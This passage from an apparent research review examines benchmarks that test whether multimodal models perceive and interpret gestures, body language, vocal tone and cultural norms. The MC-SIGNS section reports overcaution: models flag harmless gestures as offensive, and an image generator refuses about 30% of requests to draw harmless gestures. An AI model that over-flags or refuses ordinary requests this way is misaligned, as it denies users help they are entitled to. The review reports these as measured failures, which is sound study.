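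A higher fixed frame rate is practical for a test made of short clips. Five seconds at ten frames a second is 50 frames, or 3,300 tokens at low resolution. Researchers who report a score on nods or glances should also report the frame rate, because a model that failed at one frame a second may never have received the cue.

### Transcripts and direct audio

A system that transcribes speech first would give the language model only the driver's five words, "Be my guest this time." The transcript omits the pitch, loudness, speed and quality of his voice, and usually any sigh or laugh. It shows pauses and interruptions only if the software records when each word begins and ends, and it includes an "um" only if the software doesn't remove it. It does keep cues in the wording, such as Korean's respectful verb endings.

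A plain transcript would be the same whether someone refused the money quickly and warmly or flatly after a long pause. With word timings, the language model could detect the pause but not the flat tone. A developer could describe the tone in notes such as "[softly]", but then a person or another program would already have detected it.

A model that encodes audio directly can at least receive these differences. Gemini uses 32 tokens for each second of audio. If the tokens divide the sound evenly, each covers about a thirtieth of a second, and a two-second pause would take up 64 tokens. With default settings, Gemini therefore receives the timing of a voice in much finer detail than the timing of a movement. But a model that learned mainly to recognize words may have learned to ignore tone, as it did background noise. Live two-way speech models also have to respond to such cues during the conversation.

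Even a model that accepts audio may answer from a transcript. In Google's newer video mode, the model can load the transcript, the frames, the sound or any combination of them. In Google's example, the model reads the transcript of a lecture and then loads frames to check the slides, which is a sensible way to find the lecturer's main arguments. With the taxi offer, though, a model might rely on the words and never load the sound. Researchers testing tone should therefore use the fixed mode, which supplies the audio from the start.

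### Tests of body-movement perception

Mime is a useful test of whether models can interpret movement without other clues. In *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?*, Cho, Lin and colleagues (2025) recorded the movements of two actors as they mimed actions such as shooting a basketball or playing the violin. They transferred the movements to animated characters and made 860 videos, ten for each of 86 performances, varying the camera angle, character and background. Their benchmark, MIME, deliberately leaves out waving and thumbs-up.

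Models and people either chose from four options or named the action in their own words. The table compares the strongest model, Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024), with people on videos of the basic character, an animated man in casual clothes.

| Background | Gemini, four options | Gemini, own words | People, four options | People, own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 52.3% | 19.8% | 99.6% | 89.5% |
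| Matches the action | 68.6% | 51.2% | 98.5% | 89.2% |
| Conflicts with the action | 37.2% | 12.8% | 99.2% | 93.4% |

The background made a large difference to the model but hardly affected people. When someone mimed climbing in front of a concert hall, Gemini answered that they were conducting an orchestra. Models also answered multiple-choice questions almost perfectly when the same actions appeared in ordinary footage, with the barbell or basketball in view, although they may have seen some of that footage in training. A model that relies this heavily on the setting might treat any offer in an Iranian taxi as a ritual, regardless of the driver's gestures.

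The answer options could provide similar help. When the researchers showed GPT-4o mini three solved examples, its multiple-choice score rose from 41.9% to 74.4%, but its score when answering in its own words fell from 11.6% to 9.3%. Software marked the answers in the model's own words by how closely their meaning matched the expected label. It made some mistakes, such as accepting a baseball swing for a baseball pitch, but far too few to explain the gap between models and people.

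To find out where Gemini went wrong, Cho and colleagues asked it to describe each movement before naming the action. When the background was blank, its description was partly wrong in 54% of cases and completely wrong in 16%. In another 13%, the description was right but the model drew the wrong conclusion from it. This suggests most of the failures were in perception.

The two kinds of failure are harder to separate than these figures make them appear. In one case that the researchers counted as a wrong conclusion, Gemini described someone who wound up, brought an arm back and swung it forward as if to release a ball, then answered "bowling". The actor was pitching a baseball, but the description fits both sports. Gemini may have missed the detail that distinguishes them, or may have detected it and left it out.

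Point-light displays remove even more, leaving only dots that move with the main joints of a person's body. *Evaluating Point-Light Biological Motion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 158 clips of one person and 70 of people interacting, with three possible answers for each. The models averaged 38% on single people and 35% on interactions, compared with 33% for guessing. The two people who took the test scored about 93%.

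The researchers write that every model beat chance, but several of the scores they list are below a third. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, named 26% of the interactions correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, scoring 48% on questions about the intention behind an interaction.

Each model saw only eight consecutive frames of 128 by 128 pixels, which Gemini received as a single image arranged in a grid. At 30 frames a second, eight frames cover about a quarter of a second, hardly long enough to distinguish sweeping a floor from mopping it. If an answer was uninformative, the researchers tried another part of the clip, up to three times. The comparison with people would be fair only if the people also saw such short fragments. The low scores therefore show that the models could do little with a brief glimpse of movement, but not how they would have done with the whole action.

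Models have also had trouble with still dot figures, so short clips cannot explain every failure. In their paper on embodiment, Kadambi and colleagues describe a model that mistook a slightly rotated figure for a constellation. Gemini 2.0 failed to recognize even simple dot figures as human. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better, although a small rotation could still mislead it. Given that improvement between versions, scores from 2024 and 2025 may not apply to current models.

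Both benchmarks require little cultural knowledge. Someone who has never watched baseball might not recognize a pitch, and the point-light clips include a few conventional signals, such as "stop" and "come closer". But most of the actions, such as walking, climbing and lifting, look much the same anywhere. A high score would show that a model can follow a body in motion, but not whether it knows what a hand on the chest means in Iran.

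### Telling perception from cultural interpretation

A model can misinterpret a gesture by misreading the movement or by applying the wrong cultural convention. For example, if a traditional Bulgarian shakes her head to say "yes" when a fellow traveller suggests sharing a taxi, the model has to recognise the headshake and interpret it as agreement.

| Movement the model sees | Convention it applies | Its answer |
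|---|---|---|
| Shake | Bulgarian | Yes (correct) |
| Shake | Most of Europe | No (wrong) |
| Nod | Bulgarian | No (wrong) |
| Nod | Most of Europe | Yes (correct by accident) |

A test that scored only the final answer would give the last model full marks even though it made two mistakes. It would also give the two wrong answers the same score, although one model needs to learn about Bulgaria and the other may just need more frames.

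Researchers can test whether a model sees a movement separately from whether it understands it, by asking which way a person's head moved in a clip and then what the movement meant. They can also ask what the movement would mean if the clip came from another country, or compare the model's answers about the clip with its answers about a written description of the movement. The image dataset NormViz also separates seeing from judging.

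A test can never fully separate perceiving a cue from knowing what it means, because cultural knowledge also tells an observer where to look. An Iranian passenger who knows that the driver's second refusal may be sincere will listen for a hesitation before it, and a model that chooses which seconds of a video to inspect would need similar knowledge to choose well. A question such as "Did the driver pause before answering?" supplies that knowledge. The model may then detect a pause it would otherwise have missed, so researchers should first ask what the passenger ought to do and then ask about the pause.

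## How well do models judge gestures and visible behaviour?

Models often correctly identify what a gesture means from text, but do much worse when they have to recognise it in a picture or video. Four benchmarks published between February 2025 and September 2026 measure this. Two seem to contradict each other. Replacing pictures with text doubled one model's score in the first, but left another model doing no better than guessing in part of the second. The newest models tested date from late 2025, so current ones may do better.

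### Judging whether a gesture offends

Americans cross their fingers to wish someone luck, but in parts of Vietnam the gesture can be deeply offensive, especially to women. *Mind the Gesture* (Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI systems know about such differences. Its dataset, MC-SIGNS, has 288 gesture-country pairs, covering 25 gestures and 85 countries. Most of the pairs come from travel advice, etiquette guides and anthropological studies. These sources seldom mention where a gesture is harmless, so the researchers also asked language models to suggest such places.

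About five people judged each combination of gesture and country. They came from the country's region, though not always from the country itself, and labelled the gesture hateful, offensive, rude or not offensive. The researchers counted it as offensive if at least three people chose any of the first three labels, or if at least one called it hateful. They also told people to consider older generations, minorities and past uses of the gesture. A cautious model should do well under such a broad definition.

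Even so, the models, from 2023 and 2024, were too cautious. GPT-4o, which saw a cropped photograph of each gesture, flagged 87% of the offensive combinations but cleared only 42% of the harmless ones. Gemma 2B, a small text-only model, flagged 99% of both. The answer format may have contributed, because the models chose from the same four labels, three of which counted as offensive. Random guessing would therefore have flagged 75% of the gestures.

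More context did not help. When one version of the prompt added a scene, such as a man crossing his fingers at a women's community gathering in Vietnam, the vision-language models that already flagged too many gestures recognised only 15–33% of the harmless ones as harmless.

GPT-4o was far less cautious when the question did not mention offence. The researchers chose ten gestures that are harmless or friendly in the United States and asked about using them in countries where they cause offence. For example, they showed it a picture of crossed fingers and asked, "Can I use this gesture to wish someone luck in Vietnam?" GPT-4o wrongly approved the gesture 82.8% of the time. When asked directly how offensive gestures of this kind were in such countries, it flagged 86.7% of them. Travellers are more likely to ask the first kind of question, so they would have received bad advice even though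 the model could have warned them.

Yerukola and colleagues conclude that all the systems were better at recognizing offence in the United States than elsewhere. GPT-4o's tendency to flag everything complicates this conclusion in its case. It flagged gestures that are harmless in the United States 70% of the time when asked about the United States, and 86.7% of the time when asked about a country where they are offensive. Its main problem here was that its answers changed so little from one country to another.

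Image generators defaulted to US gestures more clearly. The researchers asked them to draw, for example, a person in Vietnam wishing someone luck with a hand gesture. In such cases, DALL-E 3 drew the gesture that Americans would use, and that would offend locally, 84.1% of the time, and Imagen 3 did so 60.5% of the time. When the prompt named an offensive gesture, Imagen 3 refused 47.7% of the time, but it also refused 30% of requests for harmless gestures. DALL-E 3 refused only 10.7% of requests for offensive gestures, and 4.5% when the prompt also described a scene. It refused more often when the gesture was offensive in the United States (27–41%) than when it was offensive elsewhere (8–16%).

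These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the test's design is still useful. It uses the same photograph for every country, so a model has to identify what crossed fingers mean locally as well as recognize them. However, the test requires little perception. The researchers cropped each picture to show the gesture, so a model doesn't have to find it in a busy room.

### Scoring pictures in pairs

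*NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, contains 3,272 pairs of pictures from 16 countries. Each pair keeps the country the same and changes the behaviour. In one pair, a guest at a celebration in Japan gives a present, a plate decorated with koi carp. The plate has four carp in one picture, which is offensive because the Japanese word for "four" sounds like the word for "death", and three in the other, which has no particular meaning.

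The model receives one picture at a time, along with the name of the country, and labels it culturally meaningful, inappropriate or neutral. The pictures come in contrastive pairs, and the two pictures in a pair have different labels. The model gets credit only if it labels both correctly, so giving the same answer twice always fails.

The scores of PaliGemma 2, a small model from Google, imply that it called every picture culturally meaningful. That answer is correct for 39% of the pictures, which might look like modest ability in an ordinary test, but the model got none of the pairs right.

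A model that guesses has a one-in-three chance of getting each picture right, so it would get 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of the pairs right, or 11.1%. It could do a little better by never choosing "inappropriate", the rarest label, and choosing randomly between the other two. It would then correctly label a quarter of the pairs that consist of a meaningful and a neutral picture. These make up 63.7% of the benchmark, so its score would be 15.9%.

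Twelve of the 21 models scored below 15.9%, and six of those below 11.1%. The best was Gemini 3 Flash with 25.3%, followed by Qwen2.5-VL 7B with 23.0% and GPT-5.2 with 22.7%. For comparison, a model that labelled half the pictures correctly would get about 25% of the pairs right if its mistakes were independent of each other.

Yerukola and colleagues give no human score, so it is hard to know how bad 25.3% is. Three people from the relevant country judged each pair, and the researchers kept it only if a majority agreed on the labels and the pictures passed other checks. Only 38.6% of the candidates passed, so the remaining pairs should be fairly clear to local people. But the labels are awkward, because the prompt asks how socially acceptable the behaviour is, and both "meaningful" and "neutral" behaviour is acceptable. A model could know that a red envelope is a traditional gift and a yellow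 one is not, and still put both in the same category.

Most pairs also differ in more than the behaviour. The researchers generated the two pictures separately for 65.2% of pairs, so the people and the background could change too. For another 27.6%, they used software to edit one detail of a picture and leave the rest alone. Models generally did worse on the edited pairs, probably because the two pictures differed in fewer ways.

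Only 7.2% of the pairs, about 236, consist of real photographs. The researchers searched a large collection of web images for each behaviour and found few that showed it clearly. People have little reason to photograph someone breaking a rule of etiquette, which may also explain why training data contains so few examples.

Models had the most trouble with these photographs. Yerukola and colleagues measure this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms. Averaged over the three labels, Gemini 3 Flash scored 58.4 on generated pictures and 37.0 on photographs. Four other models did better than Gemini on the photographs, including GPT-5.2, which scored 40.5. Google's software made the generated and edited pictures, which may have given Gemini a slight advantage on them. There are too few photographs to be sure, but a ranking based on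 generated pictures may not hold for images from a camera in a real room.

Kenya and India were the hardest countries, with 17 of the 21 models scoring lower on each than on the benchmark as a whole. Brazil, Argentina, Egypt and France were easier for most models. Fifteen models scored below their own average on the United States, so the results by country do not fit a simple US bias. However, the United States has only 92 pairs, which makes its result less certain than most.

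NormViz covers few of the cues that matter most for taarof. The researchers kept only norms that a single picture can show, which rules out pauses and the order of events. They also instructed the model that wrote the picture descriptions not to mention human faces. The pictures therefore test a model's understanding of objects, hands, clothing and positions much more than its understanding of smiles or glances. A model could do well on them and still misinterpret the taxi driver's expression.

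### Replacing the picture with a description

To find out why models failed, Yerukola and colleagues tested them first with a written description added to each picture, and then with the description alone. One description was "A pair of chopsticks standing upright in a bowl of rice". The table shows the percentage of pairs that models got right.

| Input | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Average of 12 models |
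|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 25.3% | 22.7% | 18.5% |
| Picture and description | 32.7% | 37.8% | 27.5% |
| Description | 40.8% | 45.3% | 32.4% |

GPT-5.2's score doubled when it was given the description instead of the picture. The gain was especially large for offensive behaviour, where its F1 score rose from 17.9 to 56.5. A model that called every picture offensive would have scored about 31, so GPT-5.2 must have missed most of the offensive behaviour when it saw only pictures. It evidently knew many of the norms, since it could apply them to a description.

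A description compensates for poor image recognition, but it also picks out the detail that matters, as the described cues in other written tests do. GPT-5.2 may have recognised the chopsticks in the picture but failed to take their position into account.

More surprisingly, models did worse with both the picture and the description than with the description alone. Yerukola and colleagues suggest that models have learned to connect pictures with general descriptions but seldom with cultural meanings, so the picture acts as noise.

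Even with descriptions, GPT-5.2 got more than half of the pairs wrong. The researchers conclude that cultural reasoning is the biggest obstacle, ahead of perception, though they caution that the experiment does not separate the causes cleanly. They may be right, but some of the remaining errors could come from the unclear boundary between "meaningful" and "neutral", which descriptions do not clarify.

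Tests on another benchmark, Motion2Mind, showed a similar gap for body language in video. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Motions*, started from Joe Navarro's *The Dictionary of Body Language*, which lists 407 cues and their possible meanings. They first tested models in writing. One task was to judge whether a meaning suited a cue, such as "feeling insecure or threatened" for crossed arms. Five of six Qwen2.5 language models were right 88–91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and only the smallest did badly. On multiple-choice questions, the larger models' answers matched the book more often than those of four trainee psychologists. These results show that the models could match cues to the meanings given in such books, which may differ from what the cues mean in practice. The book also draws mostly on Western sources.

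The researchers then collected 1,022 examples from four-second clips of films, reality shows and sitcoms such as *Friends*. When models had to choose which of four cues appeared in a clip, they were right 59–68% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Lee and colleagues put more emphasis on a second task, in which the model had to say whether a named cue appeared in the clip. OpenAI's o1 scored 45%, compared with 89% for the psychologists and 92% for people with no training. This gap is hard to interpret. A very small model, InternVL3-2B, scored 95.6%, which the researchers attribute to a tendency to answer "appears". That tendency could produce such a high score only if the named cue appeared in nearly every clip. A low score could therefore mean that a model failed to detect a smile, or that it detected the smile but tended not to answer "appears". The multiple-choice task avoids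 this problem but has no human score for comparison.

### Finding meaning where there is none

Unusually, Motion2Mind also tests whether models can ignore movements that mean nothing. In some clips, the annotators decided that a cue was plainly visible but did not point to any mental state. The model received the clip, up to a minute of dialogue and the name of the cue, then chose what the cue meant. For cues without a meaning, the right answer was "invalid".

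| | Cue has a meaning | Cue has no meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | 76.3% | 86.3% |
| People with no training | 63.3% | 73.3% |
| o1 | 64.9% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4o | 64.9% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 65.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 57.3% | 0.0% |

The larger models did as well as ordinary people on cues that had a meaning, but worse on cues that had none. The human scores come from only 50 examples, so differences of a few points are unreliable, but the gap on meaningless cues is much larger. In one clip, o1 thought a person who was just sitting forward was trying to show empathy. A model that makes this mistake could take an Iranian taxi driver shifting in his seat as a sign that he was reluctant to give a free ride.

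Models can also miss offensive behaviour. MC-SIGNS and NormViz both tested GPT-4o and found opposite errors. In MC-SIGNS, it flagged more than half of the harmless gestures as offensive. In NormViz, its F1 score for offensive behaviour was 20.5, so it must have missed at least three-quarters of the offensive pictures, unless its warnings were less accurate than random ones.

The two benchmarks test very different things. MC-SIGNS shows a single gesture, often a notorious one, and three of its four possible answers count as offensive. NormViz shows an everyday scene, and only one of its three possible answers counts as offensive. A researcher who used only MC-SIGNS would conclude that GPT-4o needs to be less sensitive, while using only NormViz would lead to the opposite conclusion. Neither result shows how the model would respond if someone asked it what was happening at a dinner party.

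### Can training close the gap?

Yerukola and colleagues also tried to teach models to recognize norms in pictures. They generated about 64,000 pictures from a separate collection of cultural knowledge, and had GPT-4o remove norms that were also in the benchmark. Each picture came with a label and an explanation of what it showed and why that mattered. They then fine-tuned (further trained) two small open models on this material.

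Qwen3-VL 4B improved from 14.9% to 27.7% of pairs and Qwen3-VL 8B from 19.6% to 26.7%. Both then beat Gemini 3 Flash. The 4B model gained most in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, by 15 to 25 percentage points, but its score for Argentina fell by 11.5 points.

It is less clear what the models learned. In a separate experiment with half as many pictures, the researchers trained the models on the benchmark's own norms, using new pictures. The 4B model scored 23.9%, compared with 23.2% after training on other norms, and the 8B model scored 26.7%, compared with 24.5%. If the models had mainly lacked knowledge of particular customs, this training should have helped much more.

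The models may have partly learned how the benchmark uses its labels. The 4B model's F1 score for neutral pictures rose from 41.3 to 62.6, as we would expect if it had learned what the benchmark means by "neutral". Its F1 score for offensive pictures rose from 12.1 to 29.8, still slightly below the 31 that a model would get by calling every picture offensive.

The improvement probably comes from more than learning the labels. All the training pictures came from an image generator, but the 4B model also improved on real photographs, from 28.2 to 36.4. Better use of the labels could explain some of that gain too, but the gain did not depend on the style of the generated pictures.

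### When the text is a transcript

Although the results so far suggest that models do better with text than with pictures, *VideoNorms* (Varimalla, Xu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) seems to show the opposite, at least for Chinese television. The researchers took 15-second clips from four American series, including *Friends* and *Suits*, and four comparable Chinese ones. Gemini 2.0 Pro proposed a norm for each scene and judged whether a character followed it. Three people from the country where the series was made then corrected its work. The final benchmark contains the 542 items with the most agreement, split almost equally between the two countries.

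The model being tested receives the norm in writing, for example that colleagues should greet each other politely, and decides whether the character follows or breaks it. The task therefore tests whether the model can apply a norm more than whether it knows one. In a second task, the model also has to give verbal and non-verbal evidence for its decision. GPT-5 compared this evidence with the annotators' and scored it from 1 to 5.

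The seven models, all small and open, each scored lower on non-verbal than on verbal evidence in both countries. On American clips, InternVL3.5 averaged 2.93 for verbal evidence and 2.20 for non-verbal. A score of 3 means the model roughly described what the person did or felt without explaining its significance, so an average close to 2 means it often failed to do even that.

The seven models received 8 or 32 still frames from each clip and a transcript from speech-recognition software, but no audio. The annotators could listen to the clips, and some of their non-verbal evidence concerns the voice, such as a woman's friendly tone when she greets a colleague. The models could only have guessed at such evidence, so the lack of audio may account for part of their low scores.

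Varimalla and colleagues then ran an ablation on the 8B version of InternVL3.5, giving it only the transcript, only the frames, or both. The scores are F1 averages over the two answers, "follows" and "breaks", and each has a margin of error of five to six points.

| Input | American clips | Chinese clips |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 69.4 | 42.5 |
| Frames only | 55.6 | 61.5 |
| Both | 71.5 | 56.4 |

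For the American clips, adding the frames to the transcript gained only 2.1 points. The researchers report this gain as statistically significant, but it is small in practice. For the Chinese clips, the frames were far more useful than the words. Adding the transcript to the frames may have hurt performance, but the drop was not statistically significant.

The researchers suggest two explanations, which they call speculative. The speech-recognition software may have been worse at Chinese, or Chinese speakers may convey more of their meaning through non-verbal cues, as Hall's theory predicts. Several other explanations are also possible.

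One explanation is that the model was guessing. Characters follow the norm in 82.9% of the Chinese clips, compared with 63.7% of the American ones. A program that always answered "follows" would score 45.3 on the Chinese clips, and one that tossed a coin would score about 44. The model scored 42.5, no better than either, so the transcripts didn't help it judge the norm. The imbalance also makes the Chinese scores fragile, because half of each score depends on only about 46 clips in which someone breaks a norm.

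Poor transcription is unlikely to fully explain why the transcripts were of so little use. The model should have had difficulty quoting transcripts full of mistakes, but when it had only the transcript, its verbal evidence scored 3.04 for Chinese clips and 2.99 for American ones. However, GPT-5 graded the evidence only where the model had given the right answer, so the other transcripts may have been worse.

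The American and Chinese halves also cover different norms. Criticism and requests for information, which a reader can often judge from the dialogue, make up 58% of the American items but only 25% of the Chinese ones. The model may have needed the frames more for the Chinese clips because Gemini and the annotators picked out different kinds of behaviour in the two halves, even if people in both countries rely on words equally.

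The frames may also have contained words. When the model saw only silent frames, its verbal evidence scored 2.41 for Chinese clips but 1.70 for American ones. That gap is hard to explain if the model could neither hear nor read the speech. Chinese series often have subtitles in the picture, and if these clips did, the model could have read part of the dialogue. In that case, "frames only" would not be a test of non-verbal cues. Rerunning the test with the bottom of the picture covered would show whether this happened.

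The use of scripted television could affect both halves. Sitcom actors exaggerate their reactions, which makes them easier to see in a still frame than the reactions of people in a real office. Models may also have seen the scripts of famous American series in training, which would make the American transcripts look more informative than they are. Varimalla and colleagues accept that this is possible but think it had little effect, because the task requires detailed judgements about particular clips. Motion2Mind, which also draws on *Friends* and *The Office*, gives some reason for doubt. In its tests, o1 picked the next line of dialogue correctly 95.7% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the psychologists, but was worse than them at explaining what cues meant, so it may have remembered some of the lines.

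Finally, the ablation covers only one model. With both frames and transcript, LLaVA-OneVision scored about the same on American clips (63.8) and Chinese ones (64.9), so it did not share InternVL3.5's weakness with Chinese material. It might have shown a different pattern without the transcript.

More frames made no clear difference. InternVL3.5 scored 71.5 with 8 frames, 72.5 with 16 and 71.9 with 32. The researchers conclude that eight are enough to capture the important visual cues. But they tested this only on the American clips with the transcript included, where the frames contributed little, so the result doesn't show that eight frames in 15 seconds, or about one every two seconds, are enough to catch a nod.

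### Why text wins in one test and loses in another

NormViz and VideoNorms appear to conflict because "text" means something different in each. In NormViz, the text describes the cue, while in VideoNorms it is a transcript of what people said, which includes the cue only if their words happen to reveal it.

| Comparison | What the text contains | Text | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| NormViz, GPT-5.2 (pairs correct) | The visible behaviour, already picked out | 45.3% | 22.7% |
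| VideoNorms, Chinese clips (F1) | The dialogue | 42.5 | 61.5 |
| VideoNorms, American clips (F1) | The dialogue | 69.4 | 55.6 |

Suppose the taxi driver says "Be my guest this time" while holding out his palm for the fare. A transcript contains only his words, so a model cannot detect the gesture, however good its knowledge of Iran. A photograph shows the palm, but the model has to pick it out from everything else in the car. A written description such as "he holds out his palm as he speaks" gives the model the cue and suggests that it is important. When the answer depends on the palm, models should therefore do best with a description, less well with a photograph and worst with a transcript.

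Transcripts become more useful than silent pictures when the answer is in the words. If the driver says "That will be ten dollars, please", the passenger needs only a transcript, and silent pictures of the same moment are nearly useless. Many of the American clips in VideoNorms seem to be like this, as they often show someone criticizing a colleague or asking a question.

The Motion2Mind results fit the same explanation. Models did well when the researchers named a cue in writing and asked what it could mean, but less well when the models had to find the cue in a clip. None of the four benchmarks tests the explanation directly, because none includes a transcript, a description and a recording of the same moment as inputs. VideoNorms has no descriptions as input, and NormViz has no speech.

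Contrastive pairs would also have made the VideoNorms ablation easier to interpret. Its clips all have different dialogue, so a model can often get the right answer from the words, and there is no way to tell which clips required the pictures. If the clips in each pair differed only in a gesture, a model with only the transcript would get 0% of pairs right unless its answers varied at random, and any higher score with video would have to come from something it saw.

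Because of the gap between descriptions and pictures, a developer who tests an assistant only on described cues could greatly overestimate how well it will interpret cues seen through a camera.

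## Do models hear tone, pauses and listener responses?

Models that take audio as input can detect some of the emotion in a voice, but unreliably, and they often reply as if they had only read a transcript. They are also poor at judging when to speak or stay quiet. Most of the tests behind these findings are about emotion or language, and very few are about culture.

A cultural test needs a cue that communities interpret differently, or a situation in which they expect different behaviour. Testing a model in another language does not necessarily provide either. For example, a model may recognize anger in English but not in Persian simply because it was trained on less Persian speech.

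### Emotion in the words and in the voice

Experiments with clashing words and tones have shown that people differ in how easily they can ignore a speaker's tone. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, asked a similar question about models. Their benchmark, LISTEN, has 7,939 multiple-choice questions about a speaker's emotion, with English clips that last 3.5 seconds on average. It has four conditions:

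- The words are neutral but the voice may not be, as when an actor says "It's eleven o'clock" angrily.
- The words and the voice express the same emotion.
- The words and the voice clash, as in sarcastic lines from television series.
- There are no words, only sounds such as laughs and sighs.

In the first three conditions, the models received a transcript, the audio, or both. One of the six, Qwen3-Instruct, received only text. The table shows how often the other five were right with audio alone.

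| | Neutral words | Words and voice agree | Words and voice clash | No words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9% | 37.6% | 36.9% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6% | 30.7% | 35.8% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 29.3% | 42.4% | 37.4% | 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 34.0% | 36.6% | 38.5% | 22.7% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 16.5% | 36.0% | 36.0% | 22.7% |
| Random guessing | 12.5% | 6.7% | 10.0% | 12.5% |
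| Always the most common answer | 16.9% | 26.5% | 39.0% | 32.6% |

A program that always gave the most common answer would have beaten every model in the last two conditions. When given a transcript as well as the audio, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42.6% on the clashing clips, slightly better than that program, but there are only 381 such questions, so the difference could be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models mostly "transcribe" instead of listening. When the words were neutral, the models tended to answer "neutral" whatever the voice sounded like. Adding a transcript to these clips lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's score from 34.0% to 19.8% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 34.9% to 41.7%, even though the transcript only repeated words already in the audio. The transcript-only scores for neutral sentences, which reach 96.6%, are not very informative because the correct answer was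 always "neutral".

The models were not completely deaf to tone. Chen and colleagues calculated what each would have scored by guessing with its own answering habits. If a model gives answer *i* in a share *pᵢ* of cases, and that answer is correct in a share *qᵢ*, the expected score is

expected accuracy = Σ *pᵢqᵢ*

This comes to 12.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on neutral sentences. The model scored 34.9% from the audio, so it must have used the voice to some extent.

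The results for sarcasm also suggest that models do more than transcribe. A model that relied only on the words should have reported the emotion they expressed. With audio, the models instead answered "ridicule" for a large share of the clips, whether the speaker was angry, disgusted or sad. With only the transcript, Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly chose other emotions, so the voice probably helped it detect the sarcasm, though perhaps not the feeling behind it.

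The models may have answered "neutral" so often because the words overrode the voice, as Chen and colleagues argue, or because the models often detected no emotion in the voice and defaulted to a safe answer. The laughs and sighs lend some support to the second explanation, since the models also tended to label these "neutral" although they contained no misleading words. The results include no human scores, so it is also unclear how obvious the emotions were.

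### Detecting a cue without acting on it

A model may also detect a vocal cue but fail to use it in its reply. In *ParaBridge*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-Omni-thinking correctly answered 52.8% of multiple-choice questions about vocal cues. They also gave it spoken requests where the right reply depends on how the speaker sounds. For example, a good assistant should be more cautious when a child asks about using a kitchen knife than when an adult does. The model adjusted its replies in only 14.6% of all cases, and in 6.1% of those that depended on a child's voice.

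The two tests use different recordings and cues, so comparing 52.8% with 14.6% does not prove that the model noticed the cues it ignored. Wang and colleagues got better evidence by adding a short instruction to pay attention to how the speaker sounded. The model then adjusted its replies to the same recordings in 29.0% of cases.

They then trained the model to behave as if it always had the reminder. The model first replied to a recording without the reminder. It then processed that reply with the reminder in place and calculated how likely each possible next word was at every point. Training moved the model's probabilities without the reminder towards those with it, so nobody had to write or label replies. After training on 1,000 recordings, the model adjusted its replies in 40.3% of cases without any reminder. The training changed the model's internal activity almost entirely in the last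 two of its 48 layers, which fits the idea that earlier layers had already registered the cues.

A model could score well on such a test by being cautious about everything. To check for this, the researchers kept the words of each request but changed the cue, for instance by using an adult's voice. The trained model reacted as if the original cue were still there in only 3.4% of cases. It did much worse in longer conversations, where its third reply still took the cue into account only 7.9% of the time.

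The recordings are in Chinese and English, and the cues mostly concern safety. Wang and colleagues have not tested whether the method works for politeness, sarcasm or accents. If the same weakness extends to taarof, a model could correctly report that the taxi driver hesitated and still give the passenger the same advice as if he hadn't.

### Replying in a suitable voice

A voice assistant also has a tone of its own. *SpeechParaling-Bench* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests how models use it, with 1,001 spoken prompts, each in English and Chinese. In the simplest task, the model repeats a sentence in a given manner, such as in a whisper or with a sigh. In a harder one, it has to change its manner partway through, for example from happy to sad. In the third, it responds to someone's speech and has to choose both what to say and how to say it.

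Gemini 3 Pro judged each model's recording against one from a fixed reference model, which was Gemini Audio for English and Doubao, a Chinese voice model, for Chinese. A win counted as one point and a tie as half, so a score of 50 out of 100 means the model did about as well as the reference. On the first task, GPT Audio scored 46 in English and 36 in Chinese. Because the reference models differed, these scores don't show that it speaks English more expressively than Chinese.

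Liu and colleagues also had people evaluate 416 pairs of recordings. The resulting rankings of the models correlated with the judge's at 0.90 for Chinese and 1.00 for English. But there were only five models, and a judge can rank so few correctly while misjudging many individual recordings.

To see why replies failed, the researchers examined Gemini Audio's results on the third task in Chinese. The model failed on 67 of 190 prompts, and in 29 of these failures (43.3%) it had overlooked how the user sounded. When one user said sarcastically that someone's work was truly "perfect", the model replied that it was glad the user thought so. The percentage comes from one model in one language, so it is weak evidence about voice assistants in general.

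The benchmark's English and Chinese prompts describe the same situations, and the judge applied the same criteria to both, so the benchmark does not test whether models adapt to different cultural norms. Prompts can ask for a "polite tone", but what sounds polite varies between cultures. Korean speakers usually lower their pitch to be polite, while the Russian women in one study raised theirs. A model could produce a voice that the judge accepts as polite but that sounds cold or childish to the listener.

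### Persian speech and Persian poetry

*PARSA-Bench* (Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 16 tasks with Persian audio. For 11 of these, it also gave the models a written version, which shows how much worse or better the models do when they have to listen. The table gives some of the results for Qwen3-Omni-30B.

| Task | Audio | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about newly written stories | 78.0% | 92.0% |
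| General multiple-choice questions | 40.2% | 59.4% |
| Formal or informal speech (F1) | 73.5 | 88.3 |
| What a spoken request is for (F1) | 46.1 | 78.7 |
| Poetic metre | 19.6% | 10.2% |
| Poetic style | 64.0% | 54.1% |

Text input produced better results than speech on nine of the 11 tasks. When the answer depends on the words, a model will make more mistakes if it first has to extract them from speech, so these results mostly measure how well it understands spoken Persian.

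Audio gave better results than text on both poetry tasks. The metre of a classical Persian poem is a pattern of long and short syllables, which a listener can hear in a recitation. Persian script leaves out short vowels, so the pattern is not fully visible on the page. In the metre task, the model received the first two couplets of a poem and chose from ten metres.

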